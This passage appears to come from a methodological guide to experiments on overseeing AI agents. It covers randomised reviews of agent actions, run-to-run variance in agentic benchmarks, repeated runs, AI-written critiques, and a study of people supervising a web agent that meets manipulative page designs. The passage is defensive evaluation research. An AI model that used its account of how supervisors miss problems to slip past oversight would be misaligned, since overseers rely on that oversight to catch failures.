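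Branching measures the value of an intervention at a moment the experimenter chose, but it doesn't show whether a supervisor would have noticed that the agent needed help. Zhang and colleagues could no longer use a common branching point when they tested automatic controllers that decided when to hand over, so they paired on 300 new tasks and the random seeds of the environment. A controller that handed over when failure looked likely succeeded on 37% of tasks, and one trained on the results of handovers succeeded on 45%, with fewer handovers.

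Replay is impossible if the agent has already sent an email or changed a live account. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomise within the run instead. In one of their experiments, a customer-service agent proposes actions such as cancelling an order, and a virtual coin toss determines whether each proposal is reviewed before it takes effect. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed proposals of the same kind gives the average effect of a review at that point when later reviews are still assigned at random. The researchers estimate that reviews raised success for several kinds of order handling.

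This design gives up pairing, but each run supplies many randomised decisions. The effects of single reviews don't add up to the effect of reviewing everything, because a review changes which actions the agent proposes later. Few runs also have all or none of their proposals reviewed. A run with ten proposals has a one in 1,024 chance of getting no reviews, so estimating what happens without reviews relies on a statistical model.

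### How much agents vary from run to run

An agent restarted from the same state can act differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, with ten runs per task for every combination of model, scaffold and temperature. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same in both runs, and then the wording differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

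The best and worst of ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This difference looks small because each score averages 500 tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one scaffold, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The variance from luck on a single task is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, roughly half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. With 40 tasks, luck alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 5 points.

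The task share for that agent is therefore about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Devstral-2, a stronger model that solved 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Both estimates are rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the task share directly by running agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use:

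| GAIA level | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: task share | GPT-5: success | GPT-5: task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

The ρ of 0.3 in the worked example is thus at the pessimistic end. With a task share of 0.7, the experiment would need about 50 tasks instead of 117. But these agents worked under a single condition. If live oversight changes which tasks agents succeed at, ρ will be lower than the task share.

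A pilot can estimate the share by running each task twice under the same condition and correlating the two sets of results. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use overestimates it when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the formula gives 0.65 from two runs and 0.56 from 64. Nearly all of this drop occurs because the formula uses the variance of the task averages without subtracting the chance variation that remains in them.

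### Several runs of each task

Averaging reduces the luck. If each task has *k* runs per condition, σ<sub>run</sub>² becomes σ<sub>run</sub>²/*k*, and the correlation between the averages rises. For 40 tasks with the variances of the worked example:

| Runs per task and condition | ρ, if oversight helps equally everywhere | Standard error, equal help | Standard error, if help varies by 25 points |
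|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 9.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 0.46 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The last column applies when the benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. Adding new tasks then reduces the standard error more than repeating the same tasks, just as adding new episodes reduces it more than repeating verdicts. Running 160 tasks once per condition gives a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 6.1 for running 40 tasks four times each per condition.

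Even so, a few repeats are useful. With one run per task and condition, the experimenter cannot tell whether a large difference on a task came from the oversight or from luck. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, reports that the same model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. With human supervisors, each repeat needs a different person, for the same reason that no judge should see two runs of one task.

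### When the help is random too

An AI-written critique is also a random draw. A second critique of run 17 might miss the bug that the first one found. A study with one stored critique per run therefore measures the effect of that particular critique in run 17. The average over 40 runs is still a fair estimate of the critique-writing system's average effect, as long as the experimenter did not generate several critiques for each run and keep the best.

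In the earlier comparison of layouts, the critique's effect had a standard deviation of 25 points from run to run. Suppose real differences between runs contribute a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance variation in how the critique is written contributes 15 (20² + 15² = 25²). With eight judges in the counterbalanced design, four read each stored critique, so a misleading one affects all four. Generating a new critique for each judge averages the chance variation over 160 critiques instead of 40, but the standard error falls only from 6.8 points to 6.5.

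The choice depends mainly on what the experimenter wants to know. Fixed critiques show how different judges respond to the same text, while generating new ones gives a better estimate of how much the system helps on each run. A compromise is to store two critiques per run and give each to two of the four judges, which also lets the analyst estimate how much the choice of critique matters.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives some idea of how much AI assessments vary. Its AI judge assessed the same runs three times, and the success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Repeating the runs themselves gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repeats are too few to say which source of variation is larger, and a written critique can vary in more ways than a verdict.

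Debates raise the same issue. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, the debate and consultancy transcripts were generated separately, so the conditions shared the question but not the transcript.

### Supervising a web agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether human supervision protects against web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 people did 16 tasks, eight alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's web agent Operator. Each task contained a different kind of manipulation. A Latin square balanced the order of tasks and conditions, and nobody was told in advance that the study was about manipulation.

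Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The rate was higher with supervision on ten tasks, equal at 100% on four, and lower on two. Tang and colleagues count the ties as improvements and so report improvement in 14 of 16 tasks. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, from 33% to 80%. On forced registration, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%, but each task had only 10 to 12 people per condition, so this is a difference of about one person.

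The study paired on the task. The same 16 tasks appeared in both conditions with different people, and each person worked in both conditions on different tasks. Pairing helped a great deal because the tasks differed widely in difficulty. The tasks' avoidance rates in the two conditions have a correlation of about 0.8, partly because each rate is an average over about 11 people. If we treat the tasks as a sample, the gain of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 4 points with pairing and 10 without it.

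People working alone produced their own runs, while supervisors watched recordings of Operator, so the episodes were different. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. The recordings removed run-to-run variation among supervisors of the same task, but they couldn't show what Operator would have done after a correction.

The supervised condition also changes two things at once, adding an agent and making the person a supervisor. To find out what supervision adds to the agent, the experimenter would compare each recording's outcome with and without a supervisor, which would restore pairing by episode.

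Supervisors avoided more manipulation but did not recognise more of it. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Many ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending a task counts as successful avoidance, so a live study should also record how many tasks were finished properly.
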